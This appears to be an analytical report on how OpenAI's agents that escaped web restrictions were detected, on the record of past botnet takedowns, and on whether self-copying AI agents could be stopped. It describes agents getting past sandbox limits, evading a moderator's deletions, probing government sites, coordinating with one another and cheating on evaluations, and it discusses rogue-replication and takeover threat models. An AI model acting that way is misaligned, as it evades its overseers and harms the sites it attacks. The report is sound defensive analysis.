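The alert that finally led OpenAI to discover its own role came from separate activity on its systems, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. During the investigation, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

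Each company had evidence that the other needed. They were in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI asked about the break-in as a worried customer. If they had compared technical details that day, they might have linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents three days sooner, although OpenAI would first have needed a reason to suspect them.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, it already had a suitable monitor but wasn't using it on these tests. Most of the dates for events inside OpenAI come from the company's own account. METR (2026) investigated the incident with Redwood Research, but their investigation didn't cover checking OpenAI's report.

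### Did anyone at DseWiki notice?

The agents on DseWiki were doing web research, apparently against a time limit, and used the wiki to leave answers for one another. OpenAI had blocked most ways of posting to the internet, but the wiki's very old software accepted edits through a method the restrictions didn't cover. According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 posts under 3,700 names.

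Accounts differ on when anyone at the wiki noticed the agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody did until late August. But according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a detailed summary of the report by the researchers who uncovered the posts, a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. By 19 June they had noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

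The Next Web itself mentions that the agents named backup pages to survive an alphabetical sweep of deletions, which they would have had little reason to do unless someone was deleting pages. SiliconANGLE reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A moderator therefore noticed the posts nine days after the first successful one, and seems to have treated them as spam. Nobody reported until late August that the posts came from OpenAI's agents.

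The accounts described themselves as agents, and about half had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. But a volunteer removing spam has little reason to find out who sent it, and no obvious person to tell. Undoing the busiest week's edits by hand would also have taken more than 200 hours, at one minute per edit.

The posts stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down, though the training run may have ended. The moderator probably didn't stop the agents, because they had already found a way to keep their pages.

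It is less clear when OpenAI itself found out. Willison quotes a Reuters report of 4 September in which people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and kept it quiet. The same people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. On 5 September it acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE.

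### Simple rules for a site that nobody watches

Blocking Microsoft's cloud addresses would have stopped all but 1.5% of the edits, but the remaining 250 or so would still have been more than ten times as many as the wiki had received in the previous decade. The agents might also have used other addresses more in response, since they adapted to the deletions within days.

A limit on posts per username would have done almost nothing, because the 18,000 posts were spread over 3,700 usernames. That is about five posts each, no more than an ordinary contributor might write.

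A limit on total edits to the wiki would have worked much better, and it wouldn't have required recognising an agent, an address or a name. If the wiki had accepted only ten edits a day from all visitors combined, the agents could have made at most 300 between 24 May and 22 June. The limit would hardly have inconvenienced people, since the site normally received one edit every six months.

An abandoned site has nobody to set the limit. The hosting company could do it instead, perhaps by switching off editing on wikis that have been quiet for years until an owner asks for it back. One host could protect many sites this way with little effort, though the agents had already found several other places to post and would probably have looked for more.

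### How outsiders found more sites

After the attack on Hugging Face, the four researchers who uncovered the wiki posts wondered whether other AI agents had left traces on the internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of old website software might have let agents post despite restrictions, and used a script to check its suggestions. DseWiki's software was near the top of one of the lists.

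Other people joined the search within hours of the report's publication on 4 September. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

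Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation. The volunteers could usually read what the agents had written but not tell which company ran them. Still, a few people using public data and an AI agent took days to find activity that the sites' owners had apparently overlooked or ignored for months.

### Requests that came through a relay

In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, researchers from Transluce, Corridor, MIT and elsewhere (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of urlquery.net, which opens suspicious web addresses and publishes the results. They found tens of thousands of requests that agents had apparently made through the service to get round limits on their internet access. The clearest evidence begins on 6 March 2026, with an attempt to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement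 statistics, and similar activity continued until at least 16 September. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025.

Much of this traffic collapsed on the same day as the posts on DseWiki did. This suggests a common cause on OpenAI's side and makes it less likely that either website acted to end the activity.

Three times in May and June, agents that couldn't get data by normal means tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Cable and colleagues linked the last two attempts to the agents that had used DseWiki.

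None of the three attempts appears to have succeeded, but the public records are incomplete. On 23 September, the day the findings came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an agent had reached non-public government information. The outside researchers had therefore found the activity around one Australian agency, but not everything the agents had done in the country.

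A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described agents that had sent requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, these agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site and tried a basic hack, which failed. They seem to have been answering a question about school counsellors and bullying in four states, from a public test of web research.

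The researchers told the department on 25 September, 100 days later. A spokesperson said the department had seen no impact on its services. This may well be true, because 200,000 requests in a day average just over two per second. That may also be why nobody noticed the traffic, since a site that watches mainly for disruption would have had nothing to investigate.

The relay made the agents harder to recognise. Their requests presumably appeared to the department's website to come from a public archive, which most sites allow. A check on the visitor's browser or address would have examined the archive's computer, not the agent's. A rate limit could still have helped. A limit of one request per second would have held an archive using a single address to 86,400 requests that day, less than half the number the agents made.

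Library and Archives Canada received only 899 recorded requests, on 28 May and 9 June, too few for a defence based on request volume to have noticed. They apparently came from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attempts to find or exploit a weakness, which only a defence that read the contents of each request could have detected. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute this activity to OpenAI.

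Other requests went to sites belonging to the White House, the Department of Justice, the Securities and Exchange Commission and several states. The agents often used these sites in ways the sites' owners hadn't intended and sometimes broke explicit rules. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information.

### How many organisations OpenAI has told

OpenAI is reviewing records that outsiders don't have. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company is analysing about 50 petabytes of data and expects that this could take months. The break-in at Hugging Face is the most severe case OpenAI has found so far.

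Hays and Jamali reported in late September that OpenAI had alerted "dozens" of institutions (*OpenAI bots meddled with multiple US government agency sites*, 2026). The later figure of more than 100 covers notices sent by 26 September, before their article came out, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The two figures may therefore describe much the same set of notices rather than a sharp increase. Four Australian government bodies were among the recipients, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

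This count includes only organisations OpenAI decided to tell, so it's a poor measure of how many failed to notice the agents. Some recipients may have blocked the agents months earlier as an ordinary nuisance. The count also combines incidents of very different severity.

### Victims, developers and outsiders

The table measures each delay from the first known access or activity in that case.

| Who noticed | Case | Delay | What they could tell |
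|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Hugging Face | 2–5 days | An AI agent system of unknown origin |
| Victim | DseWiki's moderator | 9 days | Unwanted posts |
| Developer | Hugging Face | 9 days | Its own agents were responsible |
| Outsiders | DseWiki | About 3 months | Agents, probably OpenAI's, as the company later confirmed |
| Outsiders | US Department of Education | 100 days | Agents working on a known test question |
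| Outsiders | urlquery.net | About 6½ months | Agents, some of them linked to OpenAI |

The victims noticed fastest, but the table includes only two, and both had something obvious to notice. Hugging Face also has an unusually capable security team, with its own AI models and the computers to run them. But among the companies that Anthropic's model broke into, the two that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected anything.

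A victim can act at once, but only on its own site. OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere, so its nine-day delay mattered more than the moderator's. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work involving the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July.

Outsiders were the slowest to notice and couldn't stop the agents themselves. They mainly helped by making the incidents public and telling organisations that might otherwise have heard much later. They relied on evidence that most websites don't publish, such as a complete history of edits.

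An agent on an open-weight model would have no developer watching it, so victims and outsiders would have to find it by themselves.

### The cases that nobody can count

These agents were unusually easy to find. They had to write in public for other agents to read their messages, and many put OpenAI's name or initials in their usernames. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". The agents copied pages in case they were deleted, and some discussed impersonating moderators, but they made little effort to hide what they were. An agent that worked alone under an ordinary name would have left the volunteers much less to search for.

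The search methods add to this bias. Wiedermann-Möller searched for names and phrases that earlier agents had used, so the agents he found were bound to resemble them. The other researchers used wikis, a public scanning service and a public archive because anyone can read their records. Those records would not show an agent that visited a private company's login page.

The delays in the table are also biased, because the table includes only cases that somebody noticed. Delays in undetected cases are still growing and can't be measured yet, so an average of the known cases would be too low.

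Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times. In principle the same method could estimate the number of undiscovered websites. If one team found 10 sites and another found 14, with 7 on both lists, the estimate would be 10 × 14 / 7, or 20 sites in all, 3 of them undiscovered. But the method assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. The volunteers started from the first team's data, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

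OpenAI's records could give a better answer, because they should include agents that left no public trace. The company could ask the organisations it notified whether they had already noticed the activity, and publish the share that had. That would be the first real measurement of how often websites notice agents like these, although it would cover only one company's agents, most of which weren't trying to hide.

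## What have botnet takedowns achieved?

Takedowns have cut criminals off from millions of hijacked machines, in some cases permanently. They have rarely removed the malware from those machines, and the criminals have often rebuilt their networks within weeks or months. In the best-measured campaign, against websites that sell online attacks, the drop in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

### The ways to break a botnet

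The simplest target is the command server, which police can seize or its hosting company can switch off. Investigators need help in the country where the server is, and an operator with a spare server elsewhere may have the botnet running again within hours.

Infected machines usually find the command server through a domain name, so defenders can also take away the name, with help from a registrar or a registry (the organisation that runs all the names with one ending, such as .com). To get around this, some malware contains a formula that produces a new list of names every day, and the operator has to register only one of them to regain contact. Defenders who work out the formula can register or block the names first, but they have to cover the whole list every day, with the help of every registry involved.

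Defenders who control a botnet's domain name can point it to a sinkhole, a server that records the address of every infected machine that contacts it. The records give a rough idea of the botnet's size, but the malware stays on the machines. An internet provider still has to work out which customer was using each address, and the customer has to remove the malware.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each infected machine keeps a list of some of the others and passes instructions to them, so there is no central server to seize. Defenders instead have to join the network and get their own machines onto those lists. They need researchers who understand the malware in detail, and usually a court's permission because this interferes with messages between other people's computers.

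Police who control a botnet can also use it to send the infected machines a file that removes the malware. They again need legal authority to do this, and an order from one country's court may not cover machines in another. Arresting the operators depends on the police where they live.

### Conficker and its 50,000 names a day

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, and it infected at least five million computers. Each day the infected computers tried 250 new domain names for instructions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who tried to register those names before the worm's operators could.

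FireEye, a security company, had tried the same thing in late 2008 against a spam botnet called Srizbi. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks, but it couldn't afford to continue, and they regained control. The Conficker group kept its costs down because ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees and most of the registrars involved charged nothing.

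When the group went public on 12 February 2009, it had registered every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days. Within weeks, the worm's unknown author released a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to block them. A few replied that this would break their country's rules, but the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked the entire list.

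A single missed name could undo this work. Machines with the older versions tried all 250 names, so blocking 249 would still have let the author reach every infected machine that was online that day. In March the volunteers missed two or three names through human error, and some machines used them to download the new version. Nearly a million computers ended up with it. A missed name mattered less with the new version, because each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. One name would therefore have reached about 1% of those machines.

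However, the new version could pass updates directly from machine to machine. In April the author used this route to install a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software. According to Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, close to a million people bought it, at $50 to $100 each. Blocking the names therefore failed to prevent at least one very profitable use of the botnet. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011.

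All but one interviewee thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. No such attack came, so they may be right, but nobody knows whether the botnet's author ever planned one. The Rendon Group also suggests that the publicity may have scared the author off.

The worm's formula sometimes produced domain names that somebody already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before millions of infected machines could slow down its website. The group also shut down a few legitimate sites by mistake but restored them promptly. The volunteers wore out, since many had full-time jobs. When asked what they would tell themselves a year earlier, they most often said to prepare for a longer fight.

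### The machines that nobody cleaned

The working group's members judged the clean-up much more harshly, and some called it an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with the older versions of Conficker.

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole's records to show that nearly a million machines were still infected in September 2014, more than five years after the botnet's author had lost control of it. If the number fell from between five and thirteen million to one million in that time, it halved about every 16 to 25 months. This estimate is rough because the two counts use different methods.

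Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national programmes to speed up such clean-ups. The programmes collected records of infected machines, and internet providers warned the affected customers. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that these programmes had no visible effect. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP. The comparison may be a little unfair to Germany, where staff at the national centre said much of the response to Conficker took place before it opened in 2010.

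Some providers may have decided that a botnet with no operator wasn't worth calling customers about. But a machine that has stayed infected for years is probably vulnerable to other attacks. The researchers found that some addresses with Conficker also had GameOver Zeus, a botnet that was stealing money from bank accounts.

### GameOver Zeus, a takeover rather than a takedown

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet, which made it unusually hard to disrupt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* puts its size at 500,000 to 1 million computers and the losses it caused at more than $100 million. The botnet also spread CryptoLocker, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

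The preparation took months. Motherboard reports that the FBI and its partners held weekly conference calls to plan the operation, and CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) mentions technical analysis, legal paperwork and extensive investigation. Police from more than ten countries took part, along with security companies and domain registries.

They launched the operation on Friday 30 May 2014. The FBI added its own machines to the network to "turn the distributed peer-to-peer network back into a centralized one", as Tillmann Werner of the security company CrowdStrike told Motherboard. One participant described the operation to Krebs on Security (2014) as a takeover rather than a takedown. Court orders allowed investigators to redirect infected computers to substitute servers, record their addresses and share these with organisations that could help the owners. The orders didn't involve reading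 anything on the victims' computers.

The takeover was still holding in July, when the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that all or nearly all active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). CRN's *DOJ* reports 200,407 infections in early June and 137,863 on 7 July, a fall of 31%. At that pace the number would have halved about every two months, far faster than Conficker's. The first month probably overstates the longer-term rate of clean-up, though, because warnings were fresh and the most attentive owners would have acted first.

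On 10 July, 41 days after the operation began, researchers found spam carrying a new version of the malware. It shared about 90% of its code with the original but had no peer-to-peer network. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that the old botnet was still locked down and that the criminals appeared to be rebuilding from scratch. The criminals had lost their machines but still had their software and skills. US prosecutors had charged the alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he lived in Russia.

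In a comment under that article, Andrew Conway argued that losing old machines hurts criminals less than the number of machines would suggest, because a newly infected computer has bank details nobody has stolen yet and an address that isn't on any blocklist. Citing data from the anti-spam company Cloudmark, Conway added that spam had returned to its late-May level by the end of June. This is a reader's comment, and other botnets also sent spam, but the point about new machines seems sound.

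### A botnet that outlived its operators

A kill switch worked less well on Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, video recorders and similar devices. Each infected device stores a copy of the malware and passes it to others, so Mozi can spread without a central server. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the malware down and replaced it. Many people called this a complete takedown.

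For *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for what remained of the Mozi botnet in 2025. They ran decoys that recorded Mozi's attempts to infect them, and asked infected devices for their lists of other devices. They found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day, compared with about 17,000 in an earlier study of 2022. The two studies used different methods, so the true fall could be larger or smaller.

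Mozi still spreads by exploiting the same flaws. The update removed the malware from devices but did not make them harder to infect, so a surviving copy could infect them again. By contrast, the defenders in the GameOver Zeus case stayed in control of the network after the first day, and the malware relied on criminals to spread it through spam.

### Removing malware from other people's machines

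The Emotet botnet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. The FBI identified about 1.6 million computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Ukrainian police put the damage at $2.5 billion. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced on 27 January 2021 that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's servers. Police in Ukraine arrested two people.

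Investigators then used Emotet's servers to distribute a replacement file, which stopped infected machines from communicating with the criminals. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reports that the file, created by Germany's federal police, uninstalled Emotet in late April. Police therefore removed Emotet within three months, without having to find the machines' owners or persuade them to act, whereas the owners of Conficker machines hadn't cleared that infection in more than five years. But uninstalling Emotet wouldn't have removed other malware it had already installed.

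Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after the seizure, with help from another botnet, TrickBot. TrickBot was still able to help because its own takedown in 2020 had been much less thorough than Emotet's. In October 2020 Microsoft had used a US court order to disable most of TrickBot's command servers, and the US military's Cyber Command had attacked it separately, but the operators replaced the servers and kept the botnet running.

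Qakbot followed a similar course. In August 2023 the FBI took control of the botnet, which had infected about 700,000 computers, and used it to send them an uninstaller. By December criminals were distributing a new version. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists both botnets among the malware that police acted against in May 2025.

US authorities have also removed malware from bystanders' routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had hidden its activity behind hundreds of American home and small-office routers, most of them too old to receive security updates. In the winter of 2023–24, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware and changed the routers' settings to keep it out. Restarting a router undid those changes, so it could be infected again. Replacing the router would have been a more permanent fix, but only the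 owner could do that.

### Six weeks of fewer attacks

Most reports on takedowns count what police seized, but *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to the crime itself. It studied a campaign against DDoS-for-hire services, which are websites that flood a target with traffic for a few dollars. Their customers are often young and unskilled, and some use the services to knock opponents out of online games.

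On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of these services, about half of those then operating. Police in the United States and Britain arrested seven people. A second wave of seizures on 5 May 2023 took down 13 more domains. Some of the researchers helped prepare the action by testing and ranking the services every week, which makes their fairly unflattering findings about it more credible.

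To estimate the effect, they compared weekly attack counts with what the earlier trend and the time of year would have predicted. They used four sets of data covering July 2021 to June 2023:

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% fewer | 3% to 62% |
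| AmpPot, another network of decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% fewer | 13% to 63% |
| Alerts from customers of the company Netscout (one type of attack) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% fewer | 4% to 26% |
| The services' own published totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% fewer | 5% to 20% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's statistical model, in which a coefficient c means attacks were eᶜ times the expected number. For Hopscotch, c is about −0.50 and e⁻⁰·⁵⁰ is about 0.61, so attacks were 39% below the expected number. The raw counts fell further in every case, probably because some of the fall would have happened anyway.

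The Netscout row covers only attacks that use UDP, a simple data-transfer method that these services favour. Netscout saw no significant change in attacks of the other main type. The ranges for the decoys are also wide, so the effect may have been rather small. In all four sources, however, the first wave's effect lasted about six weeks at most, and the second wave had no clear effect.

Some of the fall may be seasonal, because attack counts often drop around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

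### Why the attacks came back

Of the 48 services that lost their domains in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending. All 11 services hit in the second wave returned, in a median of 42 hours. Nine of those had also been hit in the first wave. By then, the median time operators took to get a newly bought domain working had fallen from eight hours to two.

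Traffic to the returning services' new domains was 80% to 90% lower than to their old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered. Customers may have moved to new services or found other ways to attack. Two large services that together accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves.

Many customers already knew of other sites. About a quarter of the addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other. A few customers seem not to have noticed the takedown, since their software was still sending attack orders to seized sites months later.

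In an earlier campaign, in December 2018, the FBI seized 15 domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found an immediate fall in traffic to the misconfigured machines that attackers use to amplify their attacks, but no significant change in the traffic reaching victims. But other researchers, using decoys and the services' own figures, found fewer attacks for several weeks. The 2022 action covered more than three times as many domains, yet attacks recovered about as quickly.

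Search adverts, a much cheaper measure, may have worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on adverts warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. Adverts like these might deter a teenager who thinks the attacks are legal, but they would do little to deter the people behind Emotet.

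### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, European and North American police have run takedowns as a continuing campaign, Operation Endgame. Every few months they target the programs that criminals use to break into computers and install other malware. The table's figures come from Fortune (2024), Albanian Daily News' *Operation ENDGAME Strikes Again*, SC Media, and Witts (2026), in *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*.

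| Phase | Servers | Other results | Targets include |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | Over 2,000 domains, four arrests | IcedID, SmokeLoader |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants | Qakbot, TrickBot, DanaBot |
| November 2025 | More than 1,025 | More than 100 officers took part | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium |
| June 2026 | More than 300 | 27 million stolen credentials recovered, over €41 million frozen | Amadey, StealC, SocGholish |

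Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* reports that in the June 2026 phase the authorities also repaired nearly 15,000 hacked websites that had been spreading SocGholish. This should slow the malware's return more than seizing servers alone would, because the criminals would have to break into new sites.

These large totals are a poor guide to how many people the criminals reached afterwards. Some networks recovered, and the campaign's May 2025 phase targeted new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns, according to SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, one of the targets in that phase, had resurfaced by November.

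Botnet operators may also be able to replace lost machines quickly. Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame* reports that Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. If most of those infections were new, a group that rebuilt its servers could regain that many machines in two weeks.

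A separate action in May 2025 had a similarly brief effect. Microsoft and the US Justice Department, with partners abroad, seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a password-stealing program that its developers rented to other criminals. Microsoft had found Lumma on some 394,000 Windows computers in the previous two months. The developers began restoring the service almost immediately, and it was active again within weeks.

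### Months of preparation, days of rebuilding

Police spend much longer preparing a takedown than many criminals spend recovering from one. The two waves against the DDoS-for-hire services were 142 days apart, and a typical service in the second wave was offline for less than two days. If police could keep up that pace and nothing else changed, a service that returned each time would be offline for about 1% of the year.

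The comparison looks better for the GameOver Zeus takedown. It took months to prepare, and the criminals released a new version within six weeks, but they had to start again with no machines. An attack service loses little more than a cheap domain name, whereas botnet operators who lose control of several hundred thousand computers can't use them to steal and have to infect new ones.

Takedowns lasted longer when defenders took control of something hard to replace and kept guarding it. The Conficker group was still registering domain names more than a year later, and the substitute servers for GameOver Zeus kept working after the takedown was announced. Successful takedowns therefore need continued funding. FireEye's effort against Srizbi used the same method as the Conficker group's but ended when the money ran out.

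Emotet fits this pattern less neatly. Police took its servers, removed the malware from victims' machines and arrested two people, which is about as complete as a takedown gets. Emotet still returned after ten months, because enough of the people behind it were free and another botnet could distribute the new version. Arresting all the key people might have prevented this, but that is seldom possible when they live in a country that won't cooperate. The takedown still gave potential victims a long break from Emotet.

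### Does a returning network mean that the takedown failed?

One view is that takedowns mostly lead criminals to prepare for the next one. Conficker's author increased its daily domain names from 250 to 50,000 and added a peer-to-peer system within weeks of the working group's announcement. Some operators of attack services kept spare domains ready. Vu and colleagues also mention LockBit, a ransomware group that reappeared a week after a large international operation against it. Conway, commenting on GameOver Zeus, similarly argued that takedowns achieve little unless the operators go to prison.

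The other view is that repeated disruption makes crime more expensive and less attractive, even if networks return. Some evidence supports this too. Of the 48 services hit in the first wave, 23 never came back. The researchers paraphrase one operator as writing that the business was "risky and unsustainable", and another looked for freelance programming work. Messages on the seized services' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months.

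Police have also deliberately damaged trust between sellers and customers. The National Crime Agency set up fake attack services and warned people who registered that they were breaking the law. The sites received only about 7,000 visits, but once the agency revealed them, anyone looking for a real service had reason to wonder who ran it. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reports that police used a seized database to trace customers of the SmokeLoader botnet. Criminals who rent a botnet now run the risk that police may obtain its records.

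Both views can be correct, because they concern different outcomes. The second view is better supported as an account of what happened to the sellers, some of whom left the business. But victims care about the number of attacks, which recovered. A loss of trust might reduce attacks over several years, but the study couldn't detect that because it ended less than two months after the second wave.

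Even a short-lived effect can be useful if police time it well. They usually act against attack services just before Christmas, when many young people are at home playing games. Vu and colleagues argue that repeated action could at least make these services hard to run at scale during school holidays. They would also count it as a success if only skilled individuals could still carry out the attacks.

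## Would a takedown work against an AI agent that copies itself?

Whether a takedown would work depends mostly on where the agent's model runs. If every copy uses one company's hosted model, that company can stop them all by refusing their requests. No single company can stop copies that run an open-weight model on hijacked machines, so defenders would have to keep removing them faster than the remaining copies could spread. Nobody has had to attempt such a takedown, because no known agent has spread by itself outside a laboratory.

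### What Amodei warned of

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on his website on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could "be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

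The forecast is about what a swarm could do, not a prediction that one will do it. It covers March to September 2027, so events can't yet confirm or refute it. Amodei wrote the essay to persuade AI companies to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside safety evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, largely agreed and promised the same.

### Why a takeover might be possible

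Amodei's best evidence is how the Hugging Face swarm behaved. According to Franzen, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Some risked their own test scores to run experiments whose results might help the others. Copies of an ordinary worm don't divide up work or pass on what they learn, so a botnet that did both could be much harder to contain.

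A swarm might be able to reach many machines at once. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Ortutay notes that in 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Franzen cites a Reuters report that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Researchers linked those agents to hundreds of malicious packages.

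Some researchers reply that the agents of 2026 were only doing what their training rewarded. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because an agent with no wish to escape might still take extra computing power to help with a difficult task. METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report asks whether AI systems could already start unauthorised copies inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses those findings and argues that training itself supplies a motive, because developers reward models for convincing them that a task is finished. METR found that "agents routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks".

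### Why the critics doubt it

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it has so many separate networks and technologies. An attack that works on a television box usually fails on a bank's server. An AI agent could work out a new attack for each system, but it would have to find a weakness in each one first.

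Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. The definition matters because a botnet can do a great deal of harm with a tiny share of the internet. BADBOX 2.0, with more than 10 million devices, was nowhere near a takeover. Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Both could be right, since Dhamani is talking about the entire internet and Nelson about serious damage.

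Rob T. Lee's "leash" is a stronger objection than the internet's variety. Ordinary botnet software needs very little from a hijacked device, whereas an AI agent needs a model for every decision. The swarm that inspired Amodei's forecast never faced this problem, because it ran on OpenAI's models and on computers OpenAI paid for. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Ortutay that the break-in resulted from negligence, not from a super-capable AI going rogue.

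Model providers' control over malicious agents has weakened in some places. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen malicious users switch to open models after Claude's safeguards stopped them. The agent that Symantec reported was designed to run on models that other people had left exposed. But those models still run on a limited number of machines, and the owners can close off access. To take over the entire internet by September 2027, a swarm would have to find far more computing power than any known malicious agent has used. A botnet of AI agents that lasts for months and does serious damage seems much more plausible.

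### Could rogue agents pay their own way?

In 2024, METR analysed a similar scenario, which it called rogue replication, where agents escape their developer's control, earn money, acquire hardware and avoid being shut down. METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email scams, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. It also estimated that gaming graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models.

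Suppose that renting one GPU costs $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. Each $100 million of income would then keep about 5,700 GPUs running around the clock for a year. If each GPU could serve ten agents, those GPUs would support 57,000 agents, about 80 times as many as attacked Hugging Face. The price and the ten agents per GPU are assumptions, but the result suggests that agents could become fairly numerous even if they had to pay for their own computing.

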